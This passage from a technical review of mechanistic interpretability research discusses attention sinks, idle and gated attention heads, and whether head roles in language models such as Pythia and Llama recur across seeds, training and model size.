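Some heads are idle only on certain inputs. Guo and colleagues found that head 25 of layer 16 in Llama 2 7B attends to the first token on Wikipedia text but not on computer code. Setting its output to zero substantially raised the loss on code but barely affected the loss on Wikipedia. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that becomes active when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the first token has the shortest.

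*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that induction heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models also look like pure sinks on generic text. On repeated random sequences, 84% to 93% of their attention moved to the tokens that induction requires. Pruning heads by their sink scores on text without repeats could therefore remove induction heads.

In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how many heads are idle on a given input. They compared 12 scores for identifying idle heads on 14 models and, for each input, set the outputs of the heads with the most extreme scores to zero. On average, they could switch off more than 12% of the heads and keep MMLU accuracy within 1% of the intact model's. The most reliable score was the average length of a head's output vectors, usually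 relative to other heads in its layer. Scoring heads by their attention to the first token missed some idle heads, because a head can also produce a small output by attending to several tokens with short value vectors.

The set of heads switched off could change with every input, so this doesn't mean that 12% of the heads are always idle. Permanent pruning requires the same heads to be unnecessary on all inputs.

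The best test for a particular head is to ablate it where it is most active:

1. Run the model on varied text, including code, other languages, repeated passages and long calculations.
2. Record the length of the head's output at every token, and find the tokens where it is longest.
3. Ablate the head at those tokens and measure the loss on the predictions that could depend on it.

A head that responds to rare inputs should occasionally produce outputs with a large norm, and removing those outputs should raise the loss, while a head that is always idle should produce outputs with a small norm on every token. Averaging over all tokens would hide this difference. For example, a head that lowers the loss by 2 nats on one token in a thousand and does nothing elsewhere lowers the average loss by only 0.002 nats.

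If a head's output vectors have large norms but ablating it has no effect, the head isn't necessarily idle, because another head may be duplicating its work or compensating for its removal. No test of this kind can prove that a head is always idle, because the test text may not include the input that activates it.

### Heads that can switch themselves off

If sinks form because attention weights must sum to one, they should disappear when a head can produce a small output another way. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 without making the weights sum to one. In models with 1 billion parameters, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45% to 2.5%, while the loss rose slightly from 3.07 to 3.10. In smaller models, sinks returned when the researchers rescaled the sigmoid weights to sum to one. This is strong evidence that normalization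 is a main cause of sinks.

Another approach is to keep softmax and add a gate. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply each head's output $Y$ by a gate computed from the current token's vector $X$:

$$Y'=Y\odot\sigma(XW_\theta)$$

Here $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication, $W_\theta$ contains learned weights, and $\sigma$ keeps each gate value between 0 and 1. A value near 0 switches off that part of the output. Qiu and colleagues trained several versions of a 15-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens.

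| Gate | Average attention on the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Separate values for every entry of every head's output | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One value per head | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Same values for all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Learned values that ignore the current token | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Values restricted to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The gate that can't close left the sink almost unchanged, as you would expect if sinks serve as an off switch. But removing sinks explains only part of the improvement in perplexity. The gate shared by all heads gave about 85% of the full improvement while leaving 30% of the attention on the first token. Qiu and colleagues attribute some of the benefit to the extra nonlinearity that a gate adds between the value and output weights.

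The first gated version also raised MMLU accuracy from 58.8% to 60.8%. In a longer training run with smaller models, gating made little difference on texts up to the training length of 32,000 tokens. When the researchers extended the models to 128,000 tokens without further training, the gated model scored 58.8 on a long-text benchmark, while the ordinary one scored 31.7. They suspect that sinks adapt poorly to the extension, but have no theoretical explanation. Alibaba, where most of the team works, later used gated attention in its Qwen3-Next models.

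A third option is to add a term to the softmax denominator, as in the softmax-1 variant that Sagitova and colleagues analyzed. Suppose three tokens have exponentiated scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. Ordinary softmax gives them weights of 25%, 25% and 50%. Adding 1 to the denominator reduces these to about 7%, 7% and 14%, so the head's weights add up to about 29%. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use a learned version of this term in each head, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

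DeepSeek-V4 has a similar learned sink parameter, but *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports that the model's first token can still receive substantial attention. The paper warns that sinks could also form in gated models, and recommends looking for tokens that receive high attention but have short value vectors.

These changes let heads contribute little without attending to the first token, so they do not necessarily reduce the number of idle heads. In Qiu and colleagues' best model, the average gate value was 0.12, which suggests that the gates still shut off much of the heads' output at any given token. A low first-token score in such a model is therefore weak evidence that a head is active, and researchers should measure the head's output after the gate instead.

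## Whether retraining from a new seed gives the same heads

If a new seed produced entirely different heads, a finding about a head in one model might not hold for other models of the same design. Mathematical models of attention suggest that the same functions recur across seeds, but that the initial weights determine which head takes on each one. Researchers have now retrained small language models often enough to test this, and the answer depends on what counts as "the same head".

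### Five ways to compare heads

A head's number doesn't identify it across runs. A layer adds up its heads' outputs, so exchanging all the weights of heads 2 and 7 leaves the model's behavior unchanged, and training has no reason to prefer one arrangement over the other. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which heads from different runs can correspond:

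- Function: the heads do the same job.
- Timing: they develop at a similar point in training.
- Position: they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- Relations: they interact with other heads in the same way, as when an induction head relies on a previous-token head.
- Weight geometry: their weights occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights.

Trott treats a shared function as the minimum requirement. The other four are further evidence, and heads can match on some of the five but not others. For example, two runs might both develop a head that closes brackets, but in different layers and at different times.

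### Regular timing, variable position

Trott compared the timing and position of previous-token heads between runs. These heads are an easy case because they are simple and useful for almost any text. If they varied completely between runs, more complicated heads would be unlikely to be consistent.

The runs come from *PolyPythias* (2025), which adds 45 training runs to the Pythia family, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes. A new seed changes both the initial weights and the order of the training data, so when a head appears in a different place, comparing these runs can't show which change caused it.

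Trott measured every head's average attention to the preceding token in ten English stories, using nine seeds of each of four models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. At each checkpoint, each run was scored by its highest-scoring head. This score began to rise sharply at around 1,000 updates, or 2 billion tokens. A single smooth function of the training step explained 95% of the variance across all sizes and seeds. In larger models, the rise started slightly earlier, was steeper and reached a higher peak.

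The timing agrees to within about a factor of two, but the checkpoints are too far apart to show whether it agrees more closely. Around the rise, Pythia has public checkpoints at 512, 1,000 and 2,000 updates, so runs whose heads formed at updates 600 and 950 would look the same. Induction heads seem similarly regular, judging by the settings that Aoyama and colleagues repeated with new seeds.

The layer where these heads formed varied more. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers, the strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others. Their relative depth also varied between model sizes, although later layers had less previous-token attention on average. Trott did not ablate any heads, so these heads share an attention pattern but may not all have the same effect on the output.

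Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found a similar split across training runs in heads that may help the model interpret ambiguous words, such as "lamb", which means meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". They looked for heads that attend from the noun to the word that settles its meaning. In nine seeds of Pythia-14M, this attention changed most between 1,000 and 2,000 updates. The strongest head was in layer 3 in about half of the runs and in layer 4 in the others.

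This is weak independent confirmation because the informative word always came just before the noun, so an ordinary previous-token head would also score well. Rivière and Trott checked for this in the main Pythia-14M run by inserting extra words, as in "friendly sort of lamb". One of their two candidate heads then attended mostly to "of", while the other still attended to "friendly". Ablating these heads made the model worse at separating the nouns' meanings. But Rivière and Trott did not repeat the insertion or ablation tests with the other seeds, so the split between layers 3 and 4 may be the one Trott found for previous-token heads.

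### Abilities arrive less regularly than attention patterns

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found much less regular timing. They tested whether models could continue a repeated string of numbers, using ten seeds at each of the five Pythia sizes. They dated the ability to the first checkpoint where the model ranked the right token highest.

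The ability appeared at very different points in training depending on the seed, and in some of the smaller models it never appeared. All ten runs succeeded at 160 million and at 410 million parameters, and larger models succeeded earlier on average. Baherwani and colleagues saw the same general pattern in three more tasks, including the Mary-and-John task.

They then tested whether attention patterns limited the models. They took the last checkpoint before an ability appeared and replaced the attention patterns of 16 heads with those from the next checkpoint, leaving everything else unchanged. They chose the 16 heads with the largest individual effects. This produced most of the missing ability, and replacing more patterns helped more. For repeated numbers, the model needed both a previous-token head and a head that attended to the token to be copied.

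The experiment is good evidence that learning where to attend was the bottleneck, but weaker evidence that only a few heads were involved, since the smallest Pythia model has only 24 heads.

This result probably differs from Trott's because the two studies measured different things. Trott's score can rise as soon as any one head attends to the previous token, and it averages over a lot of text. Baherwani and colleagues mainly used one prompt per task, on which several heads had to work together well enough to rank the right token first. If one run learns a pattern slightly later than another, the right token may stay in second place for thousands of updates. A previous-token head can therefore form at about the same time in every run, while the abilities that depend on it appear at different times.

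### Matching heads by attention pattern

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) compared every head, not just previous-token heads, using about 1,200 small models in 26 configurations. Twenty-four of the configurations varied the number of layers (2, 4 or 8), the number of heads per layer (8 or 16), whether the model had MLPs, and which of two optimizers was used. Bali and colleagues trained each of these from 50 seeds. They trained the other two configurations, which used the GPT-2 small architecture, one with each optimizer, from five seeds each.

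To compare two heads, they ran both models on the same 100 short prompts, turned each attention pattern into one long list of numbers, and calculated the cosine similarity of the lists. This is 1 if the patterns are identical and 0 if they have no attention in common. For head $i$ in run $m$, they found the most similar head in the same layer of every other run and averaged the results:

$$S_i=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\;\max_j\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal P}\cos\bigl(A_i^m(p),\,A_j^n(p)\bigr)$$

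Here $N$ is the number of runs, $\mathcal P$ is the set of prompts, and $j$ ranges over the heads in that layer of run $n$.

Consider a layer with two heads and a single four-token prompt. In run 1, head A attends only to the previous token and head B only to the first token. In run 2, head C gives 80% of its attention to the previous token and 20% to the current one, while head D spreads its attention evenly. In every head, the first token can attend only to itself.

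The lists for A and C, with semicolons between rows, are (1; 1, 0; 0, 1, 0; 0, 0, 1, 0) and (1; 0.8, 0.2; 0, 0.8, 0.2; 0, 0, 0.8, 0.2). Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.4. The lists have Euclidean lengths 2 and 1.74, so the similarity is 3.4 / (2 × 1.74) = 0.98. The same calculation gives the similarities for the other pairs.

| Head in run 1 | Similarity to C | Similarity to D | Best match |
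|---|---|---|---|
| A (previous token) | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| B (first token) | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

If B's best match in a third run were 0.90, its stability would be (0.72 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.81.

Head B scores 0.72 against run 2 even though neither head in run 2 concentrates on the first token. The score is high mainly because the prompt is short. With 40 tokens, the similarity between B and D would be 0.33. Bali and colleagues' main prompts had 15 to 80 tokens, so a score of 0.7 is stronger evidence of a match there than in this example.

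The formula also lets several heads in one run match the same head in another. If run 1 had two copies of A, both would match C and score 0.98. A layer can therefore look stable even when one run has several working copies of a head and another has just one.

### Middle layers, weight decay and the residual stream

In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Stability dipped further in deeper models. In the models with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was usually between 40% and 80% of the way through the model.

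Bali and colleagues also let each head match a head in any layer of the other run. This raised the scores only slightly, and most of the best matches were still in the same layer. Heads in the middle layers matched heads in neighboring layers more often. This agrees with Pythia-14M, where the strongest heads moved only between layers 3 and 4.

The optimizer had a large effect on head stability. Half of the configurations used Adam and the other half AdamW, which also shrinks the weights a little at every update (weight decay). AdamW gave clearly more stable heads in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLPs, while perplexity hardly changed. Bali and colleagues suggest that uncontrolled growth of the weights makes heads less stable. Layers with larger query weights did tend to be less stable, but the correlation ranged from −0.03 to −0.84 among the eight-layer configurations.

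The benefit of AdamW may have another explanation. Smaller query weights produce smaller attention scores, and a softmax over smaller scores spreads attention more evenly. Any two heads that spread their attention evenly will look alike, so AdamW could raise the similarity score without making the heads' roles more reproducible. Bali and colleagues checked that AdamW reduced the size of the heads' outputs, but this does not rule out the second explanation. Measuring how concentrated the attention patterns were would help test it.

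The residual stream was more stable than the heads in every configuration. The residual stream comparison used centered kernel alignment, which tests whether inputs with similar vectors in one run also have similar vectors in another. You would expect the residual stream to vary less, because different sets of heads can write the same information to it. But this measure and the one used for the heads have different scales, so the size of the gap means little.

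The same problem makes it hard to compare heads with neurons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models with different seeds and found that only 1–5% of neurons had counterparts that consistently activated on the same inputs. This figure is the share of neurons that passed a strict test, while Bali and colleagues report an average similarity, so the two results don't show that heads are more reproducible than neurons.

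### Does attention to the first token inflate the scores?

Cosine similarity gives the most influence to the largest attention weights, and in many language models these fall on the first token. Suppose two heads each give it 80% of their attention, and each gives the other 20% to a single token, but never the same one. For any one row, their similarity is

$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2+0.2^2}=0.94.$$

If the first token's value vector is close to zero, the heads' outputs depend almost entirely on the remaining 20% of their attention, where they have nothing in common. The heads could therefore perform unrelated functions and still count as a very good match.

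Bali and colleagues don't report how much attention their heads gave the first token, so we can't tell how much it raised the scores. But another of their results suggests a similar effect. Heads in the same layer were most alike in early and late layers and most distinct in middle layers. If all the heads in a layer have similar patterns, each will be easy to match with a head in another run, whatever its function. The high scores in early and late layers may therefore reflect generic patterns as much as reproducible roles. Attention to the first token seems most likely to matter in the late layers, where idle heads are common in larger models.

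First-token attention is probably not the whole explanation. Two heads that attend mostly to the first token would remain similar at any prompt length, but stability fell sharply when Bali and colleagues lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 tokens, especially in the middle layers. Some of the fall occurred because even different attention patterns overlap on short prompts, which makes the longer prompts the better test. For example, a perfect previous-token head and a perfect first-token head have a similarity of $2/n$ on a prompt of $n$ tokens, which is 0.4 for 5 tokens and 0.04 for 50.

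A direct check would be to delete the first token's column from every attention pattern, rescale the rows, and match the heads again. It would also help to compare each head's best match in another run with its best match among neighboring heads in its own run, and to count the head as stable only if the match in the other run is closer.

### Are unstable heads more important in deep layers?

Bali and colleagues conclude that unstable heads become more important with depth. They measured each head's importance by the rise in perplexity when they zero-ablated it, then correlated importance with stability within each layer. The correlations became more negative in later layers, so the less stable heads there tended to matter more. This would be troubling if true, because the most important heads would be the hardest to find again in another run.

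The evidence for this is thin, and *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* describes the correlations as small and somewhat noisy. With eight heads in a layer, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.71 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level, or about 0.58 with twelve heads. A consistent trend across many layers and configurations could still be meaningful even if no single correlation is significant, but that requires a test of the trend itself. The lay summary for the paper's conference version limits the claim to "some deeper layers", which seems more appropriate.

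Idle heads could also produce the trend. If late layers contain many heads that attend to the first token and contribute little, those heads will match one another across runs and have almost no effect when ablated. The remaining heads will look less stable and more important by comparison, even if their functions recur in every run. Duplicate and backup heads may also distort the importance scores. Repeating the analysis without the idle heads would show whether the trend persists.

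### Ten runs that divide one task differently

Attention patterns can't show whether different training runs use their heads in the same way. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this causally on the Mary-and-John task in ten runs of Pythia-160M, which has 144 heads.

They paired prompts that differed only in which name was repeated. For example, John gives the drink in the first prompt, so the answer is "Mary", and Mary gives it in the second, so the answer is "John". They ran the model on the first prompt but replaced the outputs of chosen heads at the last token with their outputs from the second. The swap succeeded if the model then preferred "John". They called a set of heads sufficient if swapping its outputs succeeded on more than 90% of 1,000 prompt pairs, and looked for the smallest sufficient set in each run.

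They also tested GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture that researchers at Stanford had trained from different seeds.

| Models | Accuracy on the task | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, ten seeds | 91–99% | One head in two runs, two in four runs, three in three runs, five in one run |
| Stanford models, five seeds | 98.9–99.8% | Two heads in every run |
| GPT-2 small | 98.9–99.8% | Three heads |

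These numbers are exact except for the run with five heads. He, Wu and colleagues showed that no single head or pair is sufficient in that run, but the search they used to find the set of five could have missed a sufficient set of three or four.

One head can be a sufficient set without performing the whole task, because the swap affects only the last token and so leaves out the heads that detect the repeated name earlier in the sentence. In GPT-2 small, the three heads are all S-inhibition heads, which pass on the signal from those name-detecting heads.

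The swapped heads have to outweigh the original signal, which the unswapped heads still carry. If three heads carried the signal equally, swapping one would leave two supporting the original answer, so it would take two swaps to change the result. A larger sufficient set can therefore mean that more heads do the same job, or that the heads carry different parts of the signal. The signal passes mainly through one specialized head in some runs and is spread over several heads in others.

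The 90% cutoff exaggerates some of the differences. A run whose best head succeeds on 91% of pairs needs one head, while a run at 89% needs at least two. But it doesn't explain the most extreme cases. The best single head succeeded on 99.4% of prompts in one Pythia run and 23.6% in another.

The Stanford models show that such variation isn't inevitable. In each of the five, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads is sufficient. If every run had a 40% chance of needing exactly two heads, as in the Pythia sample, the chance that all five would need two is about 1%. Something about the architecture or training must have made these models more consistent, but the two groups differ in too many ways to say what.

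The number of heads needed also depends on the task. In the Pythia runs, sets of two to four heads were sufficient for subject–verb agreement and for choosing between "he" and "she". For induction, the search found no sufficient set smaller than twelve heads. This fits the evidence from smaller models that induction is spread across many heads.

### Differences between checkpoints of one run

Some of the variation between seeds may depend on when training stopped. He, Wu and colleagues also compared successive checkpoints whose accuracy differed by less than two percentage points. Using cutoffs of 80%, 90% or 95%, the smallest sufficient set of heads they found changed size in 106 of 161 comparisons. In 33 of these, the change was certain because a single head was sufficient at one checkpoint but no single head was sufficient at the other.

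In the original Pythia-160M run, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from update 20,000 to the end of training at update 143,000. Over the same period, the best single head's success rate fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the smallest sufficient set ranged from one head to five. This one run therefore covered the full range of set sizes found across the ten runs at the end of training. If training had stopped at another point, the ten runs might have had different set sizes.

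Small fluctuations in success rate also account for some of these changes. In one of the Stanford models, the best pair succeeded on 95.8%, 93.7%, 94.4%, 94.0% and 96.3% of prompts at the last five checkpoints examined. With a cutoff of 95%, the number of heads required goes from two to three and back to two.

### What larger retrainings could settle

The studies mostly agree once we separate the properties they measured. Simple attention patterns recur with new seeds, form at roughly the same time and usually appear at a similar depth. The number of heads that perform the same function is much less predictable, and Trott's five senses do not include it. Two runs can have heads with the same functions in the same layers and still differ in whether one head dominates or several contribute. Bali and colleagues' score would not detect this difference because several heads can match the same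 one.

This partly supports the mathematical models. However, the division of labor among heads is usually fixed by the end of training in those models, but it kept changing in the Pythia runs while accuracy stayed nearly constant.

The largest model in any of these comparisons has 410 million parameters, and the largest in the causal comparison has 160 million. It isn't clear whether the variation between seeds shrinks as models get larger. The larger Pythia models learned to continue repeated numbers reliably across seeds, which is encouraging, but they could share this ability and still have different arrangements of heads.

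To find out, researchers would need to train models with several billion parameters from many seeds, changing only the initial weights in some runs and only the data order in others. If the arrangement of heads followed the initial weights, this would support the theory. They would also need to save many checkpoints to compare differences between runs with differences within a run. If the arrangement differed no more between two runs than between two late checkpoints of the same run, the seed would not be fixing it.

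The number of runs matters as well. If 10% of runs arrange their heads in an unusual way, a study with five seeds has a 59% chance of including none of them, and a study with ten has a 35% chance. With 50 seeds, the chance falls to about 0.5%, but researchers have so far trained that many runs only for models with eight layers or fewer.

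## Whether head roles persist with model size and further training

Most studies of heads use small models at the end of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The models people use are larger, and developers train them further to follow instructions or solve problems. The evidence so far suggests that the same types of head appear in larger models and after longer training more reliably than individual heads keep their roles.

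### Four tasks across the Pythia models

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied both size and training time in the Pythia models. These models trained on the same 300 billion tokens and have 154 public checkpoints each. Tigges and colleagues used four tasks:

- the Mary-and-John task
- choosing "he" or "she" to refer to a named person
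- completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32
- choosing "are" over "is" after "The keys on the cabinet"

They searched for each task's circuit in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and measured performance alone in models up to 12 billion. Their method treats heads and MLPs as nodes, and each route from one component's output to a later component's input as an edge. It estimates how much the answer would change if an edge carried its value from a corrupted prompt, such as one with the names swapped:

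$$\text{score}(u\to v)=(z_u'-z_u)\cdot\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left.\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial x_v}\right|_{k}$$

Here $z_u$ and $z_u'$ are component $u$'s outputs on the two prompts, $x_v$ is the input of component $v$, and $\mathcal L$ measures the change in the answer. The sum averages the gradient over $m$ points between the two prompts. If $u$'s output changes by 2 in some direction and the average slope in that direction is 0.3, the edge's score is 0.6.

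They then looked for the smallest set of high-scoring edges that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when all other edges carried corrupted values.

All the models except the 70-million-parameter one reached about the same final performance and learned each task after similar numbers of tokens. Head types also appeared at similar times. Induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, successor heads at around the same time, and name movers between 2 and 8 billion tokens.

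On the Mary-and-John task, larger models learned faster only up to a certain size. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the two largest models learned at about the same pace as the 160-million-parameter model.

Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn the most frequently useful skills first. This would explain the shared timing across the Pythia models, which all saw the same data. The timing might differ in models trained on other data.

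### New heads take over old roles

In Pythia-160M, head 5.9 was the main successor head for much of training. A head passes the test for this role if its weights raise the right successor (such as "Wednesday" for "Tuesday") above every other candidate. Towards the end of training, head 5.9 stopped passing this test as head 11.0 became a stronger successor head. The model's performance at completing year ranges stayed stable. A researcher who identified head 5.9 at an earlier checkpoint and ablated it in the final model would probably conclude that successor heads no longer mattered.

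Tigges and colleagues also checked whether the algorithm for the Mary-and-John task changed when its heads did. At every checkpoint they examined, they identified the relevant heads afresh and measured how much of the total effect came from known head types at each of three steps:

1. Name movers and copy-suppression heads change the logits.
2. S-inhibition heads affect the name movers.
3. Induction and duplicate-token heads affect the S-inhibition heads.

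If all earlier heads together changed the name movers' effect on the answer by 2 logits and the S-inhibition heads accounted for 1.2 of those, the second step would score 60%. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the first step. They did not shift sharply in any model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters when individual heads changed roles.

This is good evidence that the broad algorithm is stable, but the unexplained part could still change. The test for the third step is also loose, since a head only needs an above-average induction or duplicate-token score to qualify. Some details vary between models, too. Pythia-160M's circuit has no duplicate-token heads, and its copy-suppression heads help by making the wrong name less likely, whereas those in GPT-2 small make the right name less likely.

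Researchers also find turnover when they measure causal effects directly. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) looked for the heads that carry information about whether a subject is singular or plural. In Pythia-1B, heads 15.7 and 15.2 mattered most early in training, but head 13.7 had overtaken them by update 18,000 and stayed ahead until the end. None of the models examined had the same top three heads at updates 2,000 and 143,000.

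Xu compared the first induction heads in three models with those at the end of training, using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The similarity was 0.33 in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, and 0.29 in OLMoE. Different changes can produce the same value. If a model starts with four induction heads and ends with twelve, including the original four, the similarity is 4/12, or 0.33. If it starts with four, loses two and gains two, the similarity is 2/6, also 0.33. OLMo only gained heads, whereas Pythia and OLMoE also lost some. Heads that attended mainly to the first token did not show this turnover.

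### Larger models have larger circuits

Tigges and colleagues found that circuits in larger models changed less between checkpoints and contained more components. The correlation between model size and average circuit size was 0.60 for the pronoun task, 0.72 for the Mary-and-John and verb tasks, and 0.90 for year ranges. With only six Pythia sizes in this range, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. The four positive correlations together are more convincing than any one of them.

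They conclude that larger models use more heads of the same kind instead of making each head more specialized. This fits the view that many heads do the same job, but component counts alone can't establish it, because they include MLPs, and larger models usually have more layers and therefore more MLPs. A circuit can also grow while using a smaller share of the model, because larger models can have many more heads (Pythia-160M has 144 and Pythia-2.8B has 1,024).

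### Induction heads and function-vector heads

The importance of a head type can also change with size. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output carries a summary of the task shown by examples in the prompt. They scored heads for this second role as follows:

1. Give the model prompts such as "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago, Egypt:" and average each head's output over many prompts for the same task.
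2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows the task.
3. Replace one head's output with its average from the first step, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

If this raises the probability of "Cairo" from 10% to 16%, the head scores 0.06 on that prompt.

The comparison covered 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and used the top 2% of heads on each score. In seven models, the two sets had no heads in common, and in the other five, 5–15% of the heads overlapped. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 2%. In the smallest model, which has 48 heads, the top 2% is a single head, so zero overlap there means little.

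The scores were correlated, however. In most models, the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Induction heads were mostly in the early-middle layers, and function-vector heads were slightly deeper.

Yin and Steinhardt then mean-ablated 1–20% of the heads and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten solved examples in the prompt. Removing function-vector heads did more damage than removing induction heads, and the gap widened with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing either type had similar effects. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads, as long as the top function-vector heads were kept.

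This seems to contradict Olsson and colleagues, who linked induction heads to in-context learning, but they measured in-context learning by how much the loss falls over a passage, not by few-shot accuracy. By their measure, removing induction heads from the larger models did more damage than removing function-vector heads, though the difference shrank as model size increased.

The comparison also somewhat favors function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their causal effect on few-shot tasks but chose induction heads by their attention on random tokens. They evaluated the ablations on separate tasks, which prevents simple overfitting, but heads selected for their effect on one set of few-shot tasks are still likely to matter for another.

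### From induction to function vectors

In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around update 1,000, while function-vector scores began to rise at around update 16,000 and kept rising. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had strong induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed from function-vector heads to induction heads.

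They propose two explanations. Learning induction first may make the more complex function easier to learn. Alternatively, these heads may be polysemantic and still perform induction, but score lower on it because they now attend to other things as well.

Yin and Steinhardt prefer the first explanation because removing function-vector heads with lower induction scores still does a lot of damage. But they excluded only the top 2% of induction heads from removal, so many of the heads they removed may have performed some induction. A better test would be to prevent induction heads from forming and see whether function-vector heads still develop.

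### Do heads form earlier in larger models?

Aoyama and colleagues found that model size did not significantly affect when induction heads form in models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Trott studied models with 14 million to 410 million parameters and found that previous-token heads form earlier in larger ones.

Both results could be right, because they concern different heads. Having a previous-token head earlier does not necessarily make the rest of the induction circuit form sooner. When Singh and colleagues supplied a perfect previous-token pattern from the start of training, their model learned induction at about the usual time.

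The difference may also come from how the two studies define onset. Trott looks for the first point where the attention score rises faster than a threshold, and averages the result over thresholds from 0.01 to 0.3. Previous-token attention rises more steeply in larger models, which can make its onset look earlier. Suppose a small model's score rises by 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30 over three equal intervals, and a large model's by 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. With a threshold of 0.2, the small model's onset is in the third interval and the large model's is in the second, although both scores began to rise at the same time. Aoyama and colleagues use the first bend in a fitted curve, which does not move if the curve's height doubles. Trott got the same result with other definitions of onset, but those definitions may share this problem.

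The studies also cover different ranges of model size. Tigges and colleagues' results suggest that increasing a model's size speeds up learning only when the model is very small. Trott's smallest model has less than a third as many parameters as Aoyama and colleagues' smallest, so Trott would be more likely to detect this effect.

The definition of onset and the size range probably both contribute, but the published results can't separate their effects. Applying both definitions to both types of head in the same runs, with closely spaced checkpoints, would settle most of the question.

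Attention scores do not show when heads become useful. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) reports that a head's attention pattern and its function can appear in either order. In Pythia, the previous-token heads had their attention pattern at update 512 but did not yet pass an ablation-based test of function. In OLMo, the heads that would later attend to the first token passed that test at update 1,000, before they had the pattern.

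### Retrieval heads across model families

Retrieval heads copy facts from a long context into the answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, identified them by hiding a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asking the model a question about that sentence. A head retrieves a token if it attends most to that token in the hidden sentence while the model writes the same token. A head that retrieves nine tokens of a ten-token sentence scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues counted heads with an average score above 0.1 as retrieval heads.

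About 3–6% of heads qualified in every model tested from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families. Masking the 50 strongest lowered every model's score on the task below 50, while masking random heads had a much weaker effect.

Wu and colleagues also report that retrieval scores correlate at less than 0.1 between model families, which they attribute to differences in pretraining. But heads with the same number in separately trained models don't correspond to each other, so we can't infer much from the low correlation about whether the heads work in the same way.

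*HeadMem* (2026) compares what such heads attend to. In Llama and Mistral, the detected heads behave like induction heads, finding a word from the question in the text and attending to the token after it. In Qwen2.5, they attend to the matching word itself. Masking 16 of these heads lowered retrieval scores from 82.5 to 54.4 in Llama and from 71.5 to 44.1 in Qwen2.5. Heads in different model families can therefore serve the same function with different attention patterns, so a search for the Llama pattern might miss the heads in Qwen2.5.

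The heads that retrieve also vary from token to token. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) found that an average of 13 heads in Llama-3.1-8B retrieved each token, but 238 of its 1,024 heads did so at least once. The Jaccard similarity between the heads active at a token and the 20 heads with the highest average scores was 0.35. It fell to 0.12 for the top 100, which the researchers interpret as evidence that the active heads mostly lie outside even this larger group.

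The similarity values instead suggest that the active heads change mostly within a fairly stable pool. A set of 13 heads can have a similarity of at most 0.13 with a set of 100, so a value of 0.12 means that nearly all the active heads were in the top 100. By the same reasoning, about two-thirds were in the top 20.

Lin and colleagues also masked the heads that were retrieving each token and ran the model again. Other heads from the top 20 then became active. This looks like incomplete self-repair, because accuracy still fell from 100% to zero as the number of masked heads rose to 20.

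These results apply mainly to literal copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) warns that the copying score can miss heads that help a model paraphrase or reason about a text, and that the heads it does find generalize poorly to other domains.

### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

Retrieval heads mostly keep their role after further training. Wu and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 between the retrieval scores of base models and those of versions trained for chat or longer texts. Heads can be matched by number in this comparison because the later model starts from the earlier one's weights.

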